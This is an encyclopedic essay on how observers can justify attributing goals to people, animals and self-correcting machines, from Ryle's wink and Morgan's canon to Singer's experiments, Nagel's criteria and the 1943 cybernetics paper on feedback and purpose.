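# Purposive and structural behaviour: when is it justified to attribute a goal to an agent?

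## What is the difference between purposive and structural behaviour?

In purposive behaviour, an individual pursues an outcome and changes its means as conditions change. Structural behaviour is completely explained by the stimulus and the build that an organism or device shares with the rest of its class. Blinking when a puff of air hits the eye is structural, since almost anyone with working eyelids would do it, whereas winking at a friend is purposive. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for more than a century about how an observer can tell the two apart, at first in people and animals, later in self-correcting machines and now in AI systems.

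Purposive and structural behaviour can look exactly alike. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the example of two boys who each rapidly contract their right eyelid. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is signalling to a fellow conspirator. The anthropologist Geertz (1973) retells the example in *The Interpretation of Cultures* and adds that a camera would record identical movements. Someone who saw only the eyelids couldn't tell which boy had winked, or whether either had.

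What would justify the claim that only the second boy has a goal? Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the same puzzle about someone who raises an arm, when he asked what is left of the action once we take away the arm's upward movement. Ryle's answer for the wink was that the winker does one thing, as the twitcher does, but he does it on purpose and in a group where contracting an eyelid counts as a signal. He does not perform a mental act in addition to the muscular one. In Geertz's account, the boy acts deliberately, addresses someone in particular, has a particular message to send, relies on a code that his friend knows, and keeps the rest of the company from finding out. Hardly any of this is visible in the eyelid's movement, so an observer has to find out who is sitting where, what the friend knows, and what the boy does if the friend is looking the other way.

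### The basic terms

The systems theorist Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, defines behaviour broadly as any change in a system that is necessary or sufficient for some further event in the system or its surroundings. People, hens and clocks all behave in this sense. Someone who calls a change behaviour, rather than a reaction or a response, is interested in its consequences rather than in what led to it.

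Structure is the arrangement of parts that an individual shares with its class, such as a species or a model of alarm clock. A function is what a part, trait or act does for the class or its designer, whether or not the individual aims at it. A goal is an outcome toward which an individual directs its behaviour. Everyday English uses "purpose" for both functions and goals, which causes much of the confusion between them.

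"Purposive" also has a narrower technical sense. In Ackoff's scheme, a purposive system chooses its means but circumstances determine its goals, while a "purposeful" system chooses both. Below, "purposive" has its general sense, which covers both kinds of system.

Every purposive act depends on structure. The winker uses the same muscles and nerves as the twitcher, so finding the mechanism behind an act does not rule out a goal. The behaviour is structural only if the shared build explains all of it. Under these definitions, some behaviour is neither structural nor purposive. A tic that one boy has and his classmates lack does not come from the build he shares with them, and he is not pursuing anything by it. So showing that an act is peculiar to one individual is not enough to show that it has a goal.

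### Three things people call "the purpose" of an act

The purpose of an act can mean what it does for the species, what a designer meant it to do, or what the individual is trying to achieve. These can be completely different.

The biological function of a hen's egg-laying is to continue the species. Breeders, who act somewhat like designers, have also selected hens for heavy laying so that people can eat the eggs. The hen's own goal, if she has one, is a separate matter and may only be to find a quiet place to sit. Her laying is poor evidence that she wants chicks, since hens lay whether or not a cock has fertilised the eggs.

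A clock's maker meant it to show the time, but the clock has no goal of its own and no species to benefit. If someone sets it an hour slow, it stays an hour slow until someone corrects it. A person walking to a shop does have a goal, and no designer to speak of. The trip also has a biological explanation, since eating keeps people alive, but someone who asks why she is walking down the road at nine in the evening wants to know her own reason, which is that she has run out of milk.

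Biologists noticed this ambiguity early, and for a time they avoided it through careful wording. They wrote that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, not that it came ashore *to* lay them. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this caution rested on a mistake. He argued that one can describe a mechanism as directed at an end without accepting the Aristotelian idea that the end itself acts as a cause. In 1958 he coined the term "teleonomy" for this kind of end-directedness, and hoped to reserve "teleology" for actions that an agent plans with alternative futures in mind.

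The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr adopted the word "teleonomic" and in 1965 restricted it to systems that operate on a program of coded information. He later compared two sentences to show what is lost when biologists avoid the language of purpose. In one, the wood thrush migrates in the fall "in order to escape" bad weather and food shortages. In the other, it migrates "and thereby" escapes them. The second wording avoids attributing a purpose to the bird, but it leaves out that a program governs the migration and that the escape is not a lucky side effect.

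The concept of teleonomy gives biologists an acceptable way to speak of ends in nature, but it does not settle whether a particular bird has a goal. Mayr's definition would count both a bird that flies south on a fixed inherited heading and a bird that searches for warmth by any available route as teleonomic, provided that an inherited program lies behind each behaviour, but only the bird that searches for warmth is purposive.

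### Why one observation cannot decide

Suppose an observer watches the woman walk to the corner shop once. She comes home with a carton of milk, having also had twenty minutes' exercise, chatted with the shopkeeper, and been out of the house when her brother was due to ring. Each of these outcomes would be an ordinary reason to go, and since all four came about, the walk fits each of them equally well as her goal. The walk also had other results, such as slightly thinner shoe soles. Nobody would propose those as her goal, but we rule them out using background knowledge about what people want, since nothing in the walk itself excludes them.

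Watching the same walk more closely is of limited help, because it mostly adds to the list of results. It may reveal a telling detail, such as that she took the long way round past the park, which is evidence that milk was not her only aim. But this inference assumes that she would have taken a shorter route if she had wanted only milk. To say that she has a goal is to say, among other things, how she would have acted in different circumstances, and a single observation shows only how she acted in the actual ones.

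The same difficulty appears in the philosophy of action. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man whose pumping of water also poisons the people in a house. His single act has several descriptions, and he may intend it under some of them and not others. Donald Davidson pointed out that people often have several reasons for an act and do it for only one of them. A man may know that a clinic treats his cancer and also that its waiting room stocks his favourite newspaper, and he may go only for the treatment. So even a full list of the outcomes he foresees and welcomes would not show which one was his goal. Davidson held that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the act, though other philosophers deny that reasons are causes. If Davidson is right, there is a fact about which reason the man at the clinic acted on, but an outsider still needs some way to find it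 out.

Some goals are harder for an outsider to identify because they depend on the outsider guessing wrong. In Geertz's continuation of Ryle's story, a third boy contracts his eyelid to make fun of the winker's clumsy technique. If the mimic practises at home in front of a mirror, he is rehearsing. The original winker may also have been faking all along, to make outsiders suspect a plot where none existed. The movement is the same in every case, but the faker succeeds only if his audience attributes the most obvious goal to him.

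### Two errors and Morgan's canon

An observer can mistakenly attribute a goal to a mechanism, as when someone takes a twitch for an invitation, or can miss a goal that is there. Writers on animal minds call these mistakes over-attribution and under-attribution, and for most of the subject's history they have worried about the first.

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, first published in 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan explained why the study of other minds always carries a risk of assuming that they work like one's own. He imagined a chronometer that can reason and studies other timepieces without being able to open them. It can watch their hands and listen to their ticking, but the only mechanism it knows is its own. It would assume that every clock has a mainspring and a balance-wheel, and it would be wrong about any clock that runs on weights and a pendulum.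 Morgan thought people are in the same position with animals, because the only mind they know at first hand is their own.

He allowed that anatomy loosens the restriction, because brains can be dissected and those of other vertebrates resemble the human brain closely enough to support cautious inferences. Insects' nervous systems are so different that he declined to draw any definite conclusion about them. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*, points out the irony that in a later book he marvelled at a digger wasp that picks up a pebble in her mandibles and uses it as a hammer.

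Morgan's remedy, which became the best-known rule in comparative psychology, was that nobody may interpret an action as the work of "a higher psychical faculty" if a lower one would account for it. He was objecting to the sort of story people tell about clever dogs. A dog that learns to open a latched gate with its nose may only have stumbled on a movement that worked and repeated it, but its owner concludes that it understands latches.

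Morgan denied that simplicity was a necessary criterion of truth, with good reason, since the simplest explanation of a dog's behaviour is often that it thinks as its owner does. Yet textbooks often reduce his canon to "prefer the simpler psychological explanation". Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls this a misrepresentation and traces it back as far as 1899.

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick identifies four versions of the rule in use. The behaviourists of the early twentieth century read it as a ban on explaining animal behaviour by mental states, which assumes that only humans have them. A more common version, which he calls the Conservative Canon, requires researchers to adopt the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data. A milder version forbids them to accept a more sophisticated explanation while a less sophisticated one is available,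 but doesn't require them to accept the latter. Morgan wavered between these two. The mildest version is only a warning to students to remember Clever Hans, the horse whose apparent arithmetic was a response to his questioners' unintentional cues.

The main weakness lies in the Conservative Canon. Suppose an animal learns a task, and simple association and reasoning about means and ends explain the results equally well. A researcher who follows the Canon concludes that the animal learned by association, although the data do not favour that explanation. Suspending judgement would also avoid over-attribution, without making the researcher more likely to overlook reasoning that did occur.

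Simplicity does not justify the default, because different measures of simplicity conflict. Fitzpatrick points out that if humans and a closely related primate behave alike, one sophisticated mechanism inherited from a common ancestor may be a simpler hypothesis than two mechanisms that evolved independently. An explanation by association may also need extra assumptions about the animal's past experience. Other defenders of the canon argue that lower processes are more widespread in nature and so more probable to begin with. When they are right about a particular animal, it is because of facts about that animal, and a general rule adds nothing to those facts. For example, a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thinking.

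Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reply that Morgan's reasoning was better than his critics allow. He assumed that any organism with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. On these assumptions, if the lower faculty can already produce a certain behaviour, that behaviour cannot be the advantage for which the higher one evolved, so observing it is no reason to think the organism has the higher one. This explains why Morgan believed in his canon, which is Clatterbuck and Sober's main aim; they do not claim to defend the canon itself. Both assumptions could fail for a given species, and neither applies to a device that someone built.

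The canon ranks explanations by the sophistication of the thinking involved, not by whether they involve a goal, so a "lower" explanation may still include one. The dog that learned to open the latch by trial and error wanted to get out and had learned which movement let it do so. Its owner was wrong to credit it with understanding the latch, but he would also have been wrong to call its behaviour merely mechanical, because the dog still had a goal.

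So when rival explanations are tied, the honest response is to suspend judgement, but this is only useful if somebody then looks for an observation that would distinguish between them. Such observations are easy to make for the woman with the milk. We could see what she does if the shop is shut tomorrow, or if her brother rings in the morning instead. The American philosopher Edgar Singer built his experiments on purposive behaviour around deliberate changes of this kind.

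## How does varying the conditions reveal a purpose?

The idea of finding a goal by changing the circumstances is older than Singer. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. With nothing in the way, the filings fly straight to the magnet and Romeo walks straight to Juliet. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it indefinitely instead of going round its edge, whereas Romeo, blocked by a wall, climbs it or finds some other way to reach Juliet.

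James compared air bubbles with a frog at the bottom of a pail of water. Both rise towards the air. If someone turns a jar full of water upside down over them, the bubbles lodge beneath its base, although moving down to the rim would free them. The frog explores, swims down and comes up outside the jar. This detour is stronger evidence of a goal than a straight swim would be, because the frog first has to move away from the air. James summed up the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means" and adopted it as his criterion for the presence of a mind.

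An experimenter can also alter the animal instead of its surroundings. James describes a headless frog that wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes took this as evidence that the frog was trying to get rid of the acid. They argued that the trigger for a shotgun's right barrel doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. A frog acting purely by reflex would likewise only wave its stump in the air, as some frogs do.

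James left open whether they were right. The frog might instead use its left foot because prolonged stinging sets off a second reflex that all frogs share. In that case the left foot's movement would be as structural as the right foot's. So a single change of means is weak evidence of a goal. The evidence gets stronger as the frog copes with more changes in conditions, and with changes less like anything frogs normally meet, because the species is unlikely to have a separate reflex for each. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz provided some evidence of this kind. He removed frogs' cerebral hemispheres and found that the frogs often still escaped from under a glass bell. They could also turn over from back to belly with one leg sewn up, which takes different movements from the usual ones.

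### Singer's experimental definition

Edgar Singer, once James's assistant, wanted to define purpose in a way that experimenters could act on. Dennen (2022), in *Mind as an Experimental Object*, traces this to Singer's "philosophy of experiment". Singer held that a question of fact is meaningless if no experiment could answer it, and that anything real must make a measurable difference to how matter moves in space and time. He would therefore have said that it is meaningless to claim that a goal exists if it would not change any movement under any conditions.

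Singer took the same view of minds in general. Mind "is behavior", he wrote in 1911, and to believe that someone has a mind is to expect certain behaviour from them. Most of this behaviour never happens. Singer called it "virtual", meaning that we would have reason to expect it if we tried various experiments. So for Singer, what the woman with the milk would do if the shop were shut is part of what it is for her to want milk, and not just evidence that she wants it.

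In 1914 Singer pointed out that when an act achieves its purpose, the purpose is one of its results. To identify it, the observer gathers many similar acts by similar organisms and looks for their "average common result". Because this is an average, a particular act can have a purpose and fail to achieve it. Dennen explains that, on this definition, the purpose of a hen's laying is to produce another chicken, though not every egg becomes one.

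Averaging the results of many similar acts does not distinguish goals from functions. Blinking would have a purpose in Singer's sense, because its average common result is a protected eye. The purpose identified also depends on which acts the observer counts. If all the hens observed live on egg farms, the average common result of laying is food for people.

By 1925 Singer had a more demanding method, in which the observer changes "some circumstance of the act's universe", sees what the individual does, then changes something else. The purpose is the effect that we can expect to stay the same however much the individual's movements change. The method works only if the changes separate results that have so far occurred together. If the individual could still get one of those results but passes it up, that result was probably not its purpose.

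Singer's example was a friend whom he meets out walking. He asks where the friend is going, and then begins to make him offers.

| Singer's offer | The friend's response | Purpose eliminated | Purposes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | He is going "to the club, for dinner" | None | Dining at the club; dining well; filling his stomach |
| A good dinner with Singer at another place, X's | He accepts | Dining at the club | Dining well; filling his stomach |
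| Worse and worse dinners at X's | He keeps accepting | Dining well | Filling his stomach |
| In a separate trial, some other activity with no dinner | He accepts | Any purpose that requires dinner | None that Singer can find, which he takes as a sign of a weak will |

The friend's goal turned out to be dinner, and the club was only a means to it. Singer could have learned from a refusal too. If the friend had accepted a plain supper but turned down a pie from a stall, Singer would have known roughly how good a dinner he wanted.

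However, the experiment can't distinguish hunger from a desire for company, because Singer always invites his friend to dine *with him*. A lonely man with no appetite might accept every invitation, even to the worst dinner. To tell him apart from a hungry man, Singer would have to recommend a restaurant and say that he couldn't come. Trials can distinguish purposes only if they would lead to different behaviour in at least one trial, and an observer who hasn't thought of company won't test for it.

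An acceptance is also hard to interpret. Singer infers that the club was one of several dinners that would have suited his friend equally well. But people also drop a goal when something better comes along. The friend may have wanted to dine at the club in particular, but wanted even more to see Singer. Making the offers worse helps to rule this out, because a man who gives up the club for a bad dinner probably isn't doing it for the food.

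Singer used similar trials to measure how strong a person's will is. By his measure, the friend's will is weak if he sets out for dinner and ends up agreeing to something that has no element in common with it. This seems right for someone who abandons his plans whenever anyone suggests something else, but wrong for someone who misses dinner to pull a child out of a canal, even though a rescue and a dinner have nothing obvious in common. A single change of plan doesn't distinguish the two men, so an observer would have to see whether the rescuer also gives up dinner for trivial reasons. "No common element" can also only mean that the observer has found none, since a man who swaps dinner for the theatre may have wanted an evening out all along.

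### Acts done only once

Singer held that nobody can know the purpose of an act done only once. The same goes for an act done many times if its results never overlap. The dinner example fits this rule even though the friend takes only one walk. Each offer gives him a new choice, so Singer is comparing a series of acts, some of them imaginary.

The difficulty is more serious once the act is over and nobody can make any more offers. Suppose a man takes a train to a town he has never visited and dies on the way. Most people would say that he had some reason for going, even if no one will ever discover it. It is hard to see how Singer could agree, since he held that questions no experiment could answer are meaningless. Davidson's account of reasons as causes avoids this problem, because what caused the man to board the train is a fact whether or not anyone can find it out.

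If the man had lived, we could have asked him his purpose. Singer allowed such an answer as evidence but gave it no special authority, because a person who reports what he was thinking a moment ago relies on memory, which can be wrong. Singer compared him to someone who is better placed to see the wall behind another person's head but can still be mistaken about it.

In practice, people explain an unrepeated act by comparing it with other acts. A detective would ask what the man had done in the past and why other people take that train. Singer thought the evidence about other people was indispensable.

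### Learning about A from B, C and D

In 1917 Singer, discussing sensation, wrote that we answer questions about A's mind by studying B, C and D, and that no other kind of answer would make such questions meaningful. For example, paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, spread out evenly in a trough of water at an even temperature. If an experimenter warms one end and cools the other, they gather where the temperature suits them best. By making the temperature difference smaller and smaller, the experimenter can find the slightest difference to which they respond. Because some paramecia may be more sensitive than others, the result is statistical and gives only a probable range for any one of them.

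Dennen explains that the same approach applies to purposes, because Singer counted something as a response only if it served a purpose. The approach is also practical, since no one can put the same individual through every relevant trial, and the trials themselves may change that individual. Singer's friend would probably become suspicious after four strange invitations in a row, but if Singer made one offer to each of four similar men, none of them would have reason to be.

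But the purpose found in this way may belong to the class and not to A. Suppose fifty people on the woman's street walk to the corner shop on a given evening, and forty-six of them come home with milk. When the shop is shut, most of the forty-six go to the next one. This is good evidence that people on the street who go out in the evening usually want milk. We would therefore judge that the woman probably wanted milk, even if she went out only to miss her brother's call. Studying more neighbours would make our estimate of the probability more precise, but it wouldn't tell us whether she is an exception.

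Similarity within the class can mislead in another way. If all the paramecia gather at the same temperature, the experimenter learns what paramecia are built to do, but not whether any of them pursues warmth as a goal of its own. Adding more paramecia to the trough won't answer that question. Both problems call for repeated observations of one individual across different situations, which personality diagnosis tries to provide.

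### Plasticity, directive correlation and persistence

Singer's definitions still contain purposive language, since he refers to the result an act is "calculated to accomplish". From the 1940s onwards, several philosophers and scientists tried to describe the same pattern in purely causal terms. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls their approach the system-property theory. On this theory, a system has a goal because of how it is organised now, regardless of what its designer intended or how it evolved.

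The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite set out his version in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Take a system in an initial state *e* and a possible outcome *G*, and collect all the surrounding conditions *f* under which the system would reach *G*:

V(*e*, *G*) = { *f* : a system in state *e*, under conditions *f*, reaches *G* }

Braithwaite called this set the "variancy". If it has more than one member, the system's behaviour is plastic with respect to *G*, and the larger the set, the more plastic the behaviour. Romeo's set includes both "no wall" and "wall", whereas the filings' set includes "no card" but not "card". Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, builds a present-day definition of teleology on Braithwaite's concept.

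In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff used the term "directive correlation" for a match between what a system does and what its surroundings do. When a falcon chases a rabbit, the rabbit may turn left or right. The turn affects both where the rabbit will be a second later and which way the falcon flies, and the falcon catches the rabbit only if the two match. More generally, suppose that an earlier event *c* can take several values, each leading to a response R(*c*) and a circumstance E(*c*). The response is directively correlated with the circumstance, with respect to an outcome *G*, if every response and circumstance from the same value of *c* together lead to *G*, and no pair from different values does. If the falcon flew left whatever the rabbit did, it would sometimes catch the rabbit, but there would be no directive correlation.

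The American philosopher Ernest Nagel used two conditions, plasticity and persistence, to identify goal-directed systems. A system is plastic if it can reach an outcome by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the outcome. Nagel's account covers systems that maintain a state as well as those that seek a target. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates the first kind with the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When the level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the level is back to normal.

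All these definitions depend on the system reaching its outcome at least some of the time. Tugby discusses an objection from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse ever emerges, so there is no constant result to find. The crouching also fits the hypothesis that the cat is waiting for a bird. The natural reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Singer's virtual behaviour already allows for this, and an experimenter can test it by releasing a mouse on one day and a bird on another. Turning the reply into a general definition is harder, and Tugby finds that the most obvious attempts either have counterexamples or become empty.

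### The marble in the bowl

A marble dropped into a bowl from any side ends up at the bottom. If someone pushes it up the side, it rolls back. The marble is therefore plastic and persistent with respect to being at the bottom, and so is a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind. Nobody thinks either has a goal. The psychologist Albert Weiss compared purposive behaviour to raindrops, all of which reach the ocean "in some way or other". *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (Hull, 1937) quotes the passage as a statement of the mechanistic view.

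James's test, which blocks the path to the end point, at least excludes the marble. If someone stands a ruler across the bowl, the marble rests against it, as the filings rest against the card. The marble passes a test that changes only its starting point, and so would the filings, since they reach the magnet from many distances. But blocking the path does not exclude everything it should. A stream flows round a rock and carries on downhill, though it has no more of a goal than the marble does.

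One response is to accept that marbles and pendulums have goals. Nagel rejects this because almost every process would then be goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Another is to say that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it reaches. Bedau objects that there are probably undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and that caring about a marble does not give it a goal.

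Nagel's own repair was to require that the variables governing the system be independent. Two variables are independent if, within certain limits, either can have any value at a given moment whatever the value of the other. In a simple pendulum, the force pulling the bob back along its path is *mg* sin θ, where *m* is the bob's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and θ the string's angle from the vertical. The angle therefore determines the force, so the two are not independent. By contrast, no law of nature ties the direction of a falcon's flight to the direction in which a rabbit runs.

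Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tries five interpretations. The simplest requires any two independent variables. This excludes an ideal pendulum but not one that hangs from a rubber band, because the band's length changes with temperature, which is independent of gravity. Most real pendulums would qualify for similar reasons. If Nagel meant two independent *restoring* forces, the rubber-band pendulum would not qualify, but a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it would. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, each of which responds only to the water in the blood.

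Perhaps, then, the forces that disturb the system must be independent of the forces that restore it. All the pendulums fail this condition, but so do most systems that have goals, because a system that is working properly matches its corrections to the disturbances.

In reply to criticism, Nagel narrowed the condition. The disturbing and restoring variables must be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and reduce its steam supply when it runs too fast. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the two are linked only because someone has connected them, not by a law of nature. Bedau answers that the same holds for the marble in the bowl. If the bowl is shattered, nothing balances a push on the marble, so the balance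 depended on how the system was put together.

Nagel's condition fails even if his defenders can distinguish the governor from the marble. They might say that a disconnected governor still has arms, which can take any position, whereas a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force that could vary independently. But a weight hung from a spring has everything they credit to the governor and deny to the marble, and the weight is not trying to get anywhere. It returns to the same height whenever someone pulls it down and lets go, and once it is unhooked, the spring can have any length wherever the weight is.

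So Nagel's repair does not work. Varying the conditions is a good way to choose between possible goals when there is already some reason to think a system has one. Singer had such a reason in his friend's case, because people who walk to their clubs usually want something there. A constant result under varied conditions is not such a reason, since marbles and springs produce constant results too.

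Bedau blames the failure on the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. Other writers have added conditions on behaviour. According to *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), the psychologist Edward Tolman and the philosopher Stephen Pepper required an agent to vary its responses until it reaches the goal and also to be "docile", Tolman's word for teachable. The marble fails the second condition because repeated drops do not improve how it rolls. A predator that chased its prey by many routes but never improved would also fail, so the condition seems too strict. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also require the system to initiate the action in relation to a goal, which the marble does not do because it rolls only after somebody drops it.

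The marble also has no part that registers how far it is from the bottom of the bowl. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made feedback about the distance to a goal central to their account of purpose, which they applied to machines as well as animals.

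## Does a machine that corrects its own errors have a purpose?

A toilet tank refills to the same level after every flush because a float controls the valve. The float keeps the valve open when the water is low and shuts it as the water rises. Engineers call this negative feedback. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces such devices back to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who needed a steady flow of water for his clock. Unlike the marble in the bowl, the tank has a part that registers how far the water is from the fill line.

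During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener worked on a machine to forecast the movements of enemy pilots for anti-aircraft gunners. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) describes how Wiener came to see this predictor as a model of the pilot's mind, then of the gunner's, and then of human feedback systems in general. His paper with Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow applied the idea to purpose.

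### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside. They count any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour and ignore the object's internal structure. Since this definition covers almost everything that happens, they divide behaviour in four steps.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, because moving air keeps it up. A marble rolling down a slope is a borderline case. Its energy came from the hand that lifted it, which suggests passive behaviour, but a clock also gets its energy from the hand that wound it, and the definition of active behaviour allows for stored energy.

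*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* defines active behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, and as random if not. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. This sense of "purposeful" is much broader than Ackoff's. The phrase "may interpret" leaves open whether the goal is really there. *Goal attributions in biology* raises the same question about organisms, namely whether statements about their goals are literally true, an anthropomorphic bias, or a valuable heuristic.

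Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition was vague, but they regarded the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses the result, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. They thought experimenters who stimulated the brain's motor regions had learned so little about voluntary action because the stimulation produces a movement without the purpose that normally comes before it.

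They rejected the view that all machines are purposeful:

- Designers build a roulette wheel precisely so that it has no goal.
- A clock runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move towards any final condition.
- People use guns for definite purposes, but they can also fire them at random, so hitting a target is no part of how a gun works.
- A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, because reaching the target is part of how it works.

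The third division depends on whether signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is under way. If a target-seeking torpedo veers left, signals from the target steer it back to the right. This feedback is negative because it opposes the deviation. Positive feedback increases a deviation, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl. A snake's strike at a frog involves no feedback, because nerve signals probably could not travel from its eye to its brain and then its muscles in time to correct the movement.

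The paper is not consistent about this. It classes some purposeful behaviour as "non-feed-back", but also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal have to direct it at some time. The snake fits this second claim if seeing the frog before it strikes is enough. The paper's example of a machine set to hit a luminous object does not fit, because the machine cannot detect light and any signals from the object must have reached the person who aimed it.

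Feedback can also fail, and it can fail in similar ways in machines and people. If a light-seeking machine overshoots, and each correction overshoots further, it will swing from side to side in growing arcs and miss the light. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has a similar problem when he lifts a glass of water. His hand is steady at rest, but it swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues, who drew this comparison, suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

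The last division separates feedback with prediction from feedback without it. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that humans might differ from other mammals partly in the orders of prediction they can manage.

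In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Scientists had rejected teleology mainly because they took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. But a torpedo's rudder moves in response to the present error in its course, not to the later hit. A machine can therefore be both teleological in this sense and deterministic.

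### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly every definition in Rosenblueth and colleagues' paper. He noted that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a perfectly still object behaves whenever things around it move. He is right, but this does little to weaken their account. They had already called the bare term "behaviour" too broad to be useful, and a still object supplies no energy, so their classification does not count it as purposeful.

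The word "correlation" is a bigger problem. Taylor points out that the paper uses it only once and never defines it, and he takes it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relationship. But almost any process ends in some relationship with something else. An alarm clock that rings at seven ends in a definite time relationship with the departure of the 7.40 train, so its ringing should count as purposeful. Taylor's objection refutes the definition of "purposeful" but not the narrower definition of "teleological", which requires feedback and so excludes an alarm clock that does not correct itself when it is running late.

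He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also blows itself up and ends its run a certain distance from the harbour, so we need a reason to call the ship its goal rather than either of the other outcomes. Singer's method rules out the distance from the harbour, because the torpedo turns when the ship turns, wherever that takes it. An observer can rule out the explosion by looking at the steering. If a microphone picks up propeller noise and the rudder turns the torpedo towards it, the torpedo is correcting its direction relative to the noise, and no part of the steering detects explosions.

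This is a good answer, but it relies on the internal structure that Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to leave out. They also need that structure to exclude the weight on a spring. In Taylor's paraphrase, negative feedback occurs when the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. That is also true of the weight, since the spring pulls it up harder the further it drops. Only the torpedo has a separate part that measures the error and uses it to direct a source of energy.

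Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, and complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything they had written. They described a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

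The car with a driver and the automatic car might behave identically during the chase, but they would differ in other conditions. If the man runs up a flight of steps, the driver can get out and follow him on foot, come back tomorrow, or lose his nerve. The automatic car can only stop or hit the steps. The example shows only that two very different systems can behave alike for a while. The case for attributing a goal to a machine would be much stronger if it could do everything the driver can do, whatever it was made of.

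Taylor's own later account explains purpose by desire and belief, either of which can be tacit. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. This account suits people better than feedback does, but it helps less with cats or torpedoes, because an observer still has to work out from their behaviour whether they have any desires.

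### When the goal does not exist

The 1943 account explains purposive behaviour by signals from the goal, but the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that the goal may be missing. In his example, a cat waits at an empty mousehole and receives no signals from a mouse. Likewise, a woman who searches a drawer for keys she left at work receives no signals from the keys. Both are still pursuing something, so signals from the goal can't be what makes behaviour purposive.

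The best repair is to put the standard inside the system. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a house at 12 degrees gets no signals from a room at 20 degrees, because no such room exists yet. It compares the temperature it registers with its own setting. A person has nothing as simple as a dial, but *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes a similar point about looking for misplaced car keys, where we know what we want and past experience guides us.

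With this change, the feedback account survives Scheffler's objection, but it is still hard to say what outcome the cat's internal standard specifies. We can read a thermostat's setting from its dial, but we can only infer the cat's standard from how it treats whatever comes out of the hole. If the cat catches both mice and voles, we still don't know whether it had expected a mouse in particular.

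### Whose purpose is it?

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a self-steering machine, such as a torpedo, serves a purpose without having one. The purpose belongs to the people who built and launched it. An animal acts because it needs things and must keep feeding itself to exist at all, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off.

If a towed decoy makes the same noise as a ship's propellers, the torpedo will chase it, and the navy will call that a mistake. But the steering has worked normally, because the torpedo turned towards the noise exactly as it would have turned towards a ship, so it made a mistake only by the navy's standard. A gull that swallows plastic has also made a mistake, but we can explain why without mentioning anyone else's plans, since plastic won't keep the gull alive. In a recent account along these lines, Barandiaran and Rama ground the norms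 that make error possible in how a living system maintains itself, whereas most writers appeal to its evolutionary history.

Jonas's objection refutes the claim that feedback gives a machine a goal of its own. The feedback account can still explain how a machine's behaviour is directed at an outcome that somebody else wants. Every torpedo of the same model would steer the same way towards the same noise, so the steering is structural even though it is flexible.

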